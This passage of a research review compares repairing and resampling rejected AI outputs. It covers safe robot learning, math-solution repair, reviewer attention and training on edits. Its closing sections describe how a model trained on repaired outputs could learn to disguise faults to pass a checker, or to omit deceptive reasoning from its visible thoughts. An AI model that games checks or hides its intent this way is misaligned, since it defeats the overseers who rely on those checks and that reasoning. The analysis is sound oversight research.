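Robotics offers a test of repair in which false passes don't occur. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways to keep a robot safe while it learns a task by trial and error. The checker uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to calculate where an action could lead. It may reject a safe action, but it never passes an unsafe one as long as the model covers everything that can happen.

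They compared three methods. Action projection is minimal-edit repair, since it replaces a rejected action with the closest safe one. Action replacement replaces it with another safe action, chosen either at random or by a backup controller. Action masking lets the robot choose only among safe actions from the start. When the robot has a fixed list of actions, masking sets the probability of the unsafe ones to zero and scales up the rest in proportion, which gives exactly the distribution p_C.

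Krasowski and colleagues tested projection, masking and replacement with random safe actions on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each. None of the three methods allowed a safety violation. On the drone, the harder task, replacement produced a higher average reward than projection or masking and intervened less often.

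Krasowski and colleagues found two practical problems with projection. An action at the edge of the safe set often leaves few safe actions for the next step, so after several bad proposals in a row the robot has almost none left. Small numerical errors can also make an action at the edge unsafe, or leave the software unable to find a nearest safe action. They suggest that future versions move the action inside the safe set by a margin that the system learns. The lack of a margin also makes other minimal repairs fragile, but here it causes problems within a few steps.

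Blanke and colleagues describe a similar problem in models that generate physical states through many small, noisy steps. If the software moves the result of every step to the nearest state that physics allows, the process can get stuck in a small part of the allowed region and never produce many of the states it should.

The drone result is weaker evidence for resampling than it may appear. The main comparison drew replacement actions uniformly from the safe actions, not from the robot's own policy. That works for a drone with two controls, but a text drawn uniformly from all those that pass a checker would almost always be gibberish. Masking resembles resampling more closely, but only when there is a fixed list of actions. For continuous actions, the benchmark's version of masking shrinks the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range, so it changes safe proposals too. The averages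 combine both versions of masking.

The benchmark also measures success differently than an overseer would. Every method was perfectly safe, so the benchmark compares how well robots learn under each kind of correction. The main comparison fed corrections back into training in the simplest way, and some of the alternatives helped projection and hurt replacement. The earlier studies that Krasowski and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one study of driving, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another, agents reached the goal more often with projection, possibly because the masked version had only three actions to choose from.

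One of the reviewed methods, by Shao and colleagues, resembles the combination described above. It samples random actions near the rejected one, carries out the closest safe one, and uses a backup action if none is safe.

### Leaving right answers alone

The most useful comparison for language models comes from *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026), which tests a method called GuardedRepair on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math word problems. A model had already solved 95.6% of them, leaving 58 errors. Rule-based checks flagged 508 of the solutions for signs of error, such as bad arithmetic or a quantity attached to the wrong thing.

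For each flagged solution, a stronger model writes up to three candidates. It can see the old solution and a hint about the suspected fault. A candidate takes the place of the old solution only if it changes the answer and satisfies further rules, one of which requires the working to support the final number. Otherwise the old solution stays. Xia compared this with asking the stronger model for fresh solutions:

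| Method | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Solve the flagged problems again | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
| Up to three fresh solutions, with the same acceptance rules | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| GuardedRepair | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

The methods in the last two rows used the same model and the same number of calls. They differ only in whether the model was given the old solution and the hint.

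Most of the reduction in harm comes from leaving unflagged solutions unchanged. Restricting the stronger model to flagged problems cuts the broken answers from 47 to 7. The acceptance rules and extra attempts cut them to 3, and showing the model the old solution and the hint cuts them to none and fixes five more errors. Of the 508 flagged solutions, 465 were right, so a system that blocked every flagged solution would have discarded about eleven right answers for every wrong one.

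Surprisingly, a stronger model scored only 93% when it solved everything again, compared with the weaker model's 95.6%. Something about the set-up, perhaps the answer format, may have lowered its score. If so, the score for fresh solutions in the third row may also be too low.

Repair broke some right answers when Xia repeated the repair stage three times with the same initial solutions. These runs fixed 19, 13 and 12 errors and broke 0, 1 and 2 right answers. The last run did almost the same as the fresh solutions, which fixed 12 errors and broke 3 right answers. On four samples from another set of arithmetic problems, where the first model was much weaker, GuardedRepair fixed between 87 and 104 errors and broke between 0 and 6 right answers.

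GuardedRepair also isn't minimal-edit repair, because each candidate is a complete new solution of at most four steps, and the method doesn't limit how much it may differ from the original. One of the three prompts tells the model to keep the old answer if it is defensible, but another tells it to solve the original problem and treat the old solution only as a warning. The results support keeping the original by default and telling the model where the fault may be, but they don't show whether small edits are better than large ones.

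### The same effort spent on new attempts

GuardedRepair gets its hints from outside the model. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested models that had to find their own mistakes, and compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model solves the problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. Mirzaei counted every token that a self-correction method produced, including the critiques, and gave repeated sampling the same number. The models had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500.

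One of the methods was Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, here for three rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Self-Refine | Repeated sampling, same tokens as Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
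| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below repeated sampling in every comparison. In five of the six rows, it scored exactly the same as a single attempt, so its three rounds of criticism either left the answers alone or broke as many as they fixed. Self-Refine used five or six times as many tokens as a single attempt, and using them for new attempts instead would have raised the score.

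A similar method, Reflexion, has the model judge whether its answer is right, then reflect and retry if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model judged its answers right on all 300 questions, so it never retried. When Mirzaei forced the models through three rounds, they scored 4.2 to 10.1 points below repeated sampling. An overseer who relies on a model to report its own faults should at least record how often the model reports one.

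Each individual difference is uncertain because the sample has only 150 questions. Ten of Mirzaei's 36 comparisons are statistically significant after correction within each setting, and only two are after the strictest correction. But the method did worse than repeated sampling in all 18 comparisons that involve a model inspecting its own output. The models are very small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may be better at finding their own mistakes.

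Repeated sampling with a vote also differs from resampling after a rejection, because it has no checker and needs answers that are easy to compare. A vote across sixteen answers about paracetamol could select a maximum dose, but the sixteen paragraphs of advice would all be different, so there would be no most common one to send. Mirzaei notes that the realistic alternative for such tasks is to pick one sample arbitrarily, and that self-criticism may well do better.

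### Revising until nothing changes

A system can also revise an answer for a while and then start a new one. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a simple signal to decide when to switch. They start with four solutions to a problem and have the model revise each one. They instruct it to correct errors and their consequences, preserve wording that needs no correction, and copy the solution exactly if nothing is wrong.

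The model revises without randomness, and the prompt contains no record of earlier rounds, so once a revision leaves a solution unchanged, every later revision would too. The method then stops revising that solution, counts its answer as a vote, and starts a new solution. When the computing budget runs out, the method selects the most common answer.

With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH-500, this method scored 84.6%, the same as spending the whole budget on new solutions and voting. It was faster because the software can check copied text in blocks instead of generating it word by word. In one timing test, the median question took 78.5 seconds instead of 176.5. At equal computation, the method matched voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. On a set of logic and spatial puzzles, it scored lower than voting with all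 five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

Switching to new solutions contributed more than revising did. When Bilal and colleagues prevented the method from starting new solutions, its MATH-500 score fell to 81.5%. Across settings, revising the initial solutions added at most 2.5 points, and new solutions added 3 to 6 points.

In the MATH-500 runs with the largest budget, the revisions turned 663 wrong answers into right ones and 357 right answers into wrong ones. A version that wrote a separate critique before each correction fixed 244 answers and broke 258. Another version, which kept sampling continuations of the old solution, fixed 218 and broke 278, and its accuracy dropped from 79.3% to 59.0% as its budget grew.

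Bilal and colleagues define net repair as the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, divided by the number of revisions. It predicts fairly well when revising is worthwhile (the correlation is 0.76). Where net repair was above 0.25%, their method beat voting by 1.3 points on average, and where it was negative, voting did better by 8.7 points. An overseer can calculate net repair only for questions with known answers, so they have to measure it in a test beforehand.

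In one example from Bilal and colleagues, revision corrected a mistake that a majority vote over fresh solutions did not. The question asks what shape the equation (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10 describes. The answer is an ellipse, but the equation looks like that of a circle, and "circle" won a vote among 61 fresh solutions by 34 to 27. One of the solutions under revision also answered "circle" in its first two drafts. The next draft derived the right equation and called it an ellipse, but went back to "circle" at the end. The third revision kept the first 602 tokens and replaced the last 65 with 17 that gave the right answer. New attempts tend to repeat a popular mistake, whereas revision can catch a contradiction between the middle of a solution and its end. Bilal and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

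A solution that has stopped changing, which is the signal to switch, may still be wrong. Waiting for that signal isn't always best either. On one benchmark, switching as soon as the final answer stayed the same, even if the wording was still changing, was 2.2 points more accurate.

### Why the results differ

How well repair works depends largely on whether the model or an outside source finds the error. GuardedRepair used hints from outside rules and fixed more errors than fresh attempts did. Self-Refine relied only on the model's own feedback and did no better than a single attempt. Similarly, Madaan and colleagues found earlier that models could correct some mathematical mistakes once an outside source showed them which answers were wrong.

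The quality of the first output also matters. When Xia's stronger model solved every problem again, it fixed 22% of the wrong answers and broke 3.7% of the right ones. At those rates, solving everything again raises accuracy only if fewer than about 86% of the first answers are right. The first model was right 95.6% of the time, so solving everything again broke more answers than it fixed. These rates would change with a different first model, but any method that can break good answers needs to break very few of them.

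The studies also measure different things. Mirzaei compares accuracy for a given number of tokens, which favors new attempts if they use few tokens and are easy to combine. Bilal and colleagues hold computation equal and also measure speed, where copying old text helps. Xia counts broken answers separately, which highlights the benefit of keeping the original. None of the three limits the size of an edit, so none directly compares minimal-edit repair with resampling.

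All three measure correctness, not safety. Accuracy counts breaking a correct answer and fixing a wrong one equally. In Xia's worst rerun, which fixed 12 answers and broke 2, repair does more harm than good if breaking an answer is more than six times as bad as leaving an error in place. For the fresh solutions, which fixed 12 and broke 3, the threshold is four times.

Voting may also work less well for safety than for mathematics. Wrong answers to a maths problem often differ from one another, so the right answer can win even if it appears in fewer than half of the attempts. But if a model gives a harmful answer to a disguised dangerous request on most attempts, voting will select the harmful answer.

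A vote among checkers avoids that problem because the checkers judge whether an answer is acceptable, not which answer is most common. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) have several language models vote on each output and generate a new one until enough of them approve. In their mathematical model, the failure rate falls exponentially as the overseer spends more, and they report that the model predicts a working system's performance reasonably well. But adding checkers helps less if they tend to miss the same errors, as Iyengar's judges did.

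## What repair shows overseers and teaches models

Every repair leaves a rejected output, a corrected one and the difference between them. An overseer can use these to review the model's work, notice when that work gets worse, or train the model. If the overseer discards the rejected outputs, users and managers won't see the failures that were repaired.

### Reviewing a marked change

A short, marked change looks easier to review than a new text, and the developers who compared code repairs for Zhu and colleagues found the smaller ones easier. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a writing tool that confines AI edits to one part of a document at a time. One participant said its highlighted changes saved time and effort. Another, using an ordinary editor for comparison, asked for an external tool to show the differences.

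Large rewrites also give a reviewer more to catch. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes attempts to reword scientific papers without changing their claims. None of the 28 whole-paper rewrites passed the checks, because the rewrites altered hedges or presented planned work as finished. Of the single-paragraph edits that could be checked, 70.5% passed. Length alone could explain this gap. If each paragraph independently had a 70.5% chance of passing, a 20-paragraph paper would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

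Marking changes saves the most time when the reviewer already knows the rest of the text. Someone checking a colleague's revised article has usually read the first version, but nobody has read a chatbot's answer before the repair. A reviewer who sees one changed figure therefore has to read the whole answer or trust the parts that the checker passed.

Checking a suggested change takes time too. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which GPT-4o drafted a patch whenever a reviewer commented on a colleague's code. When reviewers could see the patches, code spent 5.5% longer in review, because reviewers felt obliged to check each patch before approving the code. Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's authors. In a second trial, the delay disappeared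 and authors applied about as many patches as before. The trials compared patches with no patches, so they don't show whether an edit takes less time to review than a fresh version. But they suggest that an overseer should decide who checks the edits instead of adding them to the work of someone who is already reviewing something else.

### Where reviewers look

Marks also influence where a reviewer looks. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers started with nothing, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted fault and that the researchers presented as automatic:

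| Starting point | Planted faults found (median) | Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 484 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 371 | 56 minutes |
| A review listing every planted fault | 100% | 407 | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from one of these reviews added very little to it, although developers who started without one found just as many faults. The automatic review seems to have replaced part of the developers' own search. There is no sign that either kind of review saved time, though the differences in time are not statistically significant.

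A current model would probably list more of the faults than GPT-4, which is now old. But reviewers also concentrated on the listed lines when the list was perfect, so a better model may not remove the effect. The experiment used comments instead of edits, and an edit may hold attention even more because the problem already appears to be solved. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after the reviewer has finished their own. An overseer could likewise show the repaired answer without marks first and reveal the marks afterwards, but this would lose most of the time the marks were meant to save.

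People often approve AI suggestions without checking them closely. Many participants in *TreeWriter* did so even though the tool asked them to confirm each change. Writers interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) treated suggestions as the default and tended to accept those that didn't contradict what they had meant to say. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analysed 66,239 log entries from 113 developers and found that the developer's habits and the project's preferences were the most important predictors of acceptance, so an approval reflects the person who gave it as well as the edit.

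Surveys give a more cautious picture. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found them less willing to accept an AI's revisions than a person's without further explanation, even when the code had passed its automated tests. For changes that affect performance, 23.0% were willing to accept a person's revisions on those terms, compared with 12.1% for an AI's. These are questionnaire answers, and people who say they want an explanation may still accept revisions without one when they are busy.

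Human review can still remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Marking edits does not help a reviewer find a missing warning about liver disease, for example, because there is no text to mark.

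Reviewers also need to see the actual change, which may differ from the editor's description of it. In the experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students chose from a list of eight suggestions, a format the researchers copied from commercial products. A language model then reprocessed the whole draft to include the suggestions they had selected. With this design, a person can approve eight sensible suggestions and receive a draft with a ninth change. Ordinary software can compare the two texts and mark every difference, including any missing from the editor's summary.

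### What a record of repairs can show

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day about medicines. One day in March, the checker rejects 200 of the answers. One day in June, after a model update, it rejects 3,000. If an editor repairs every rejected answer, users get 10,000 passing answers on both days, and anyone who judges the chatbot by its delivered answers will think nothing has changed.

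Repair also hides how bad the failures were. An answer that gives 8 g and one that gives 80 g both become "4 g".

Resampling also hides failures, and it is harder to notice in the answers than repair because it leaves passing answers in their usual proportions. Repair piles answers up at the checker's limit. An auditor who sees an unusual number of answers at exactly 4 g might suspect that something is correcting them, but couldn't tell from this what the original answers were. With resampling, the main clue is the extra computation. In this example, the average number of draws per answer rises from 1.02 to 1.43, an increase of 40%.

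Keeping the originals recovers most of the information that repair or resampling hides. For each rejected output, the overseer can store the user's request, the original, the marked change, the delivered text, the checker's version, and its reason for the rejection. With resampling, the overseer should also store every discarded draft. An auditor can then count the failures, see how serious they were, and check a sample of the repairs for any that the checker wrongly passed. The overseer can also run a new checker on the old originals. But these records cover only failures that the checker caught, so the auditor still needs a random sample of outputs that passed the first time. Storing the originals is also risky because they may include private details or dangerous instructions.

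The overseer can track repair records over time. Krasowski and colleagues measured how often a safety filter changed a robot's actions, and a lower rate generally went with better performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily early in training and less as the car learned to drive safely. For a deployed model, a rising repair rate would be a warning. The size of the edits also matters, because a model might fail as often as before but need 40 words changed per repair instead of two. The location of the edits can help the overseer find the cause. If most edits change doses for children, the overseer knows which questions to investigate.

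Meta has tried showing its engineers a related measure, the "drift" score in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which estimates how far code is from what its author intended. Across 193 pairs of successive versions, drift fell by an average of 11.82 points, and authors who saw the score reduced it by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. The effect is small, and authors who looked at the score may have been more careful to begin with.

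Edit size can be a misleading warning signal. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, mostly because of features of the text such as readability. Edits may therefore shrink because a model has become more fluent, even if it is no more accurate. They may also shrink because the editor has started rewording a wrong dose, for example as "eight g", instead of correcting it. They may grow because the overseer has switched to an editor that rewrites text unnecessarily.

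A single score also doesn't show what changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* raises this problem with earlier studies of medical notes, which often reported one similarity score per note. The overseer should therefore keep the original and repaired texts as well as the scores.

### Learning from a corrected action

If a model gets no feedback about repairs to its outputs, nothing trains it to stop making the errors that required them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a robot with no information about its safety filter may repeatedly attempt the same unsafe action. The overseer can use the record of repairs to train the model, but has to decide whether the model should learn from the original outputs or the repaired ones.

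If a filter changes an action during reinforcement learning, the reward that follows belongs to something the model didn't choose. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to handle this. Suppose a chatbot writes "8 g", an editor changes it to "4 g", and the user gives the answer a good rating:

| Scheme | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Original action | "8 g", with the good rating |
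| Original action with a penalty | "8 g", with the good rating minus a penalty |
| Corrected action | "4 g", with the good rating |
| Both | "8 g" with the penalty, and "4 g" with the good rating |

The first scheme rewards the model for a mistake that the editor fixed, but it lets the model learn from its own behaviour, which some training algorithms require. The third rewards the right action, but the model may seldom have taken that action on its own. Constitutional AI's training on revised answers resembles the third scheme, except that the model learns by imitating the revisions, without rewards.

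On the simulated drone, the penalty produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions on average, whether the filter chose the nearest safe action or a random safe one. Drones trained with the penalty even scored higher than the average for drones trained without a filter. A constant penalty was enough, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning and that the model could find unintended ways to avoid the penalty.

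Learning from the corrected action, alone or together with the original, helped when the correction was the nearest safe action and hurt when it was a random one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a random replacement usually changes the action more, so the result is less like what the drone's own policy would produce. Small repairs may therefore make better training examples than large ones.

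Nearest-action repair has its own weakness in training, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose a car must steer at least 5 degrees to the right to be safe. If one car proposes 3 degrees to the right and another proposes 20 degrees to the left, the filter changes both to 5 degrees to the right. Both cars then get the same reward, which doesn't reflect how much further off the second proposal was.

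A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores this information. A common choice is

penalty = w × (distance between the proposed and the corrected action)²,

where w sets its strength. With w = 1, the first car loses 4 points and the second loses 625. In effect, the edit cost becomes part of the training signal.

Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on four tasks with two learning algorithms. With one of the algorithms, the penalty clearly improved results for a pendulum and a drone, improved them slightly for managing a building's energy use, and made them slightly worse for steering around obstacles. In the obstacle task, the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles, so safety and performance conflict. These results are for the best of four values of w, and too large a value sometimes made results considerably worse. A chatbot that loses points for every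 edit might similarly learn to avoid all questions about doses.

### Training on the edit alone

Language models can learn from edits more directly. In *Second Thoughts are Best* (2022), Liu, Jia and colleagues computed a minimal sequence of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn an unacceptable text into an acceptable one. In one example, "Sally takes the bracelet without asking" becomes a sentence in which Sally asks her mother if she can borrow it. They trained a small GPT-2 model to write out the edits before the corrected text, so that a person could inspect and change them. Training on edits alone made many of the corrected texts generic, so the researchers added a second stage of training to make the texts fit the situation.

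*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) presents a much newer method that trains on little except the edits. It aims to make models obey instructions about how to reason, such as to reason in Chinese, use no commas or stay within a word limit. The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that initially obeyed only 13% of the time.

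The model writes out its reasoning. An editor, either a simple script or GPT-5, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation. After at most ten edits, the researchers keep the example only if it complies. For example, if the model is told to reason in Chinese but starts in English, the editor replaces the opening with Chinese and repeats this until the model carries on in Chinese by itself. If the model then gives its final answer in Chinese too, a last edit switches it back to the English the user expects.

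The replaced spans average less than two tokens. Training minimises the average of

−log π(replacement | everything before it),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the replacement. The model doesn't have to imitate the rest of the text. A second term in the training objective discourages it from drifting away from its original behaviour in the passages it wrote after each edit.

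The offline version of the method uses a fixed set of edits to the original model's reasoning. The online version keeps collecting new edits as the model improves. Yakovleva and colleagues compared both with ordinary imitation of the same edited texts, imitation of GPT-5's complete responses, and reinforcement learning with a reward for complying. These are the percentages of responses that obeyed the instruction, and of correct answers on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems without any such instruction:

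| Training | Instructions like those in training | Unseen kinds of instruction | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating the edited texts in full | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating GPT-5 in full | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits only, offline | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits only, online | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The second and fifth rows use the same texts. Training on only the replaced spans more than doubled compliance compared with training on every word, probably because most of the words have nothing to do with the instruction. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since one reward for a long text doesn't show which part was wrong. Imitating GPT-5 worked nearly as well as the best edit training, but the model lost 18 points in mathematics, perhaps because GPT-5's way of reasoning didn't suit it. The edit-trained models lost two to four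 points. On a second model, from Nvidia, offline edits raised compliance from 8% to 79%, and online edits raised it to 96%.

Online training did best on familiar instructions, but on new kinds, such as an instruction to compare two approaches before choosing one, it did only half as well as offline training. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that once the model stops making its most obvious mistakes, the new edits concentrate on the mistakes that remain on the six kinds of instruction used in training. The fixed edits used in offline training still cover the full range of the original model's failures.

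Removing the term that limits drift lowered offline compliance only from 87% to 85% on familiar instructions, but from 68% to 30% on unseen ones. So the edits taught the model to follow instructions, but much of its ability to follow unseen ones depended on keeping the rest of its behaviour stable.

In another experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues used online edits to teach the model to draft an answer, review it and revise it. On prompts with a single requirement of a kind used in training, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. Accuracy didn't improve on other kinds of requirement. The model detected a fault in only 18% of its 631 faulty drafts, and 62% of its revisions of those drafts succeeded, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine.

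### Learning to pass the checker

Models trained to satisfy an imperfect check often learn to pass it without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Training on repaired outputs could have this effect, because an edit counts as successful if the result passes the check.

The results of Yakovleva and colleagues can't settle the question, because a script can tell with certainty whether a text contains a comma, and for such instructions passing the check is nearly the same as meeting the requirement. Krasowski and colleagues' work with robots doesn't settle it either, because their checker never passed an unsafe action.

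Edit training could even make the problem worse, because its focus on the changed tokens teaches a disguise as effectively as a correction. Suppose an editor disguises the fault in one answer out of five by changing "8 g" to "eight g", and each answer is 300 tokens long. The disguise is one token in 1,500 for a model trained to imitate the full texts, but one example in five for a model trained only on the edits.

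The best reply is that an edit can show the model what was wrong. A penalty shows only that an answer was rejected, and the model may find any way to avoid the next one, including spelling out numbers. An edit from "8 g" to "4 g" shows the model what it should have written. This reply is convincing when the editor targeted the fault, but much weaker when a loop kept trying edits until one passed. The overseer should therefore have people audit a sample of the edits before training on them, and remove those that hide a fault without fixing it.

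The overseer also needs to find out what the model learned from training, since the rejection rate falls whether the model has stopped making the mistake or started hiding it. A second checker that wasn't used in the editing or training can help. If both checkers rejected 20% of answers before training, and the first now rejects 2% and the second 18%, the model has mostly learned to get past the first. If both now reject about 2%, it has probably learned to avoid the fault, unless both checkers miss the same errors.

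Edits to a model's reasoning need particular care, because overseers read that reasoning to find out what the model intends to do. If an editor deletes a sentence about deceiving the user and the model trains on the result, the model may learn to leave the sentence out and deceive the user anyway. Yakovleva and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to suppress reasoning that matters for safety. They point out that this person would have to write down the instruction and produce the edits, both of which others can inspect if someone has kept them.
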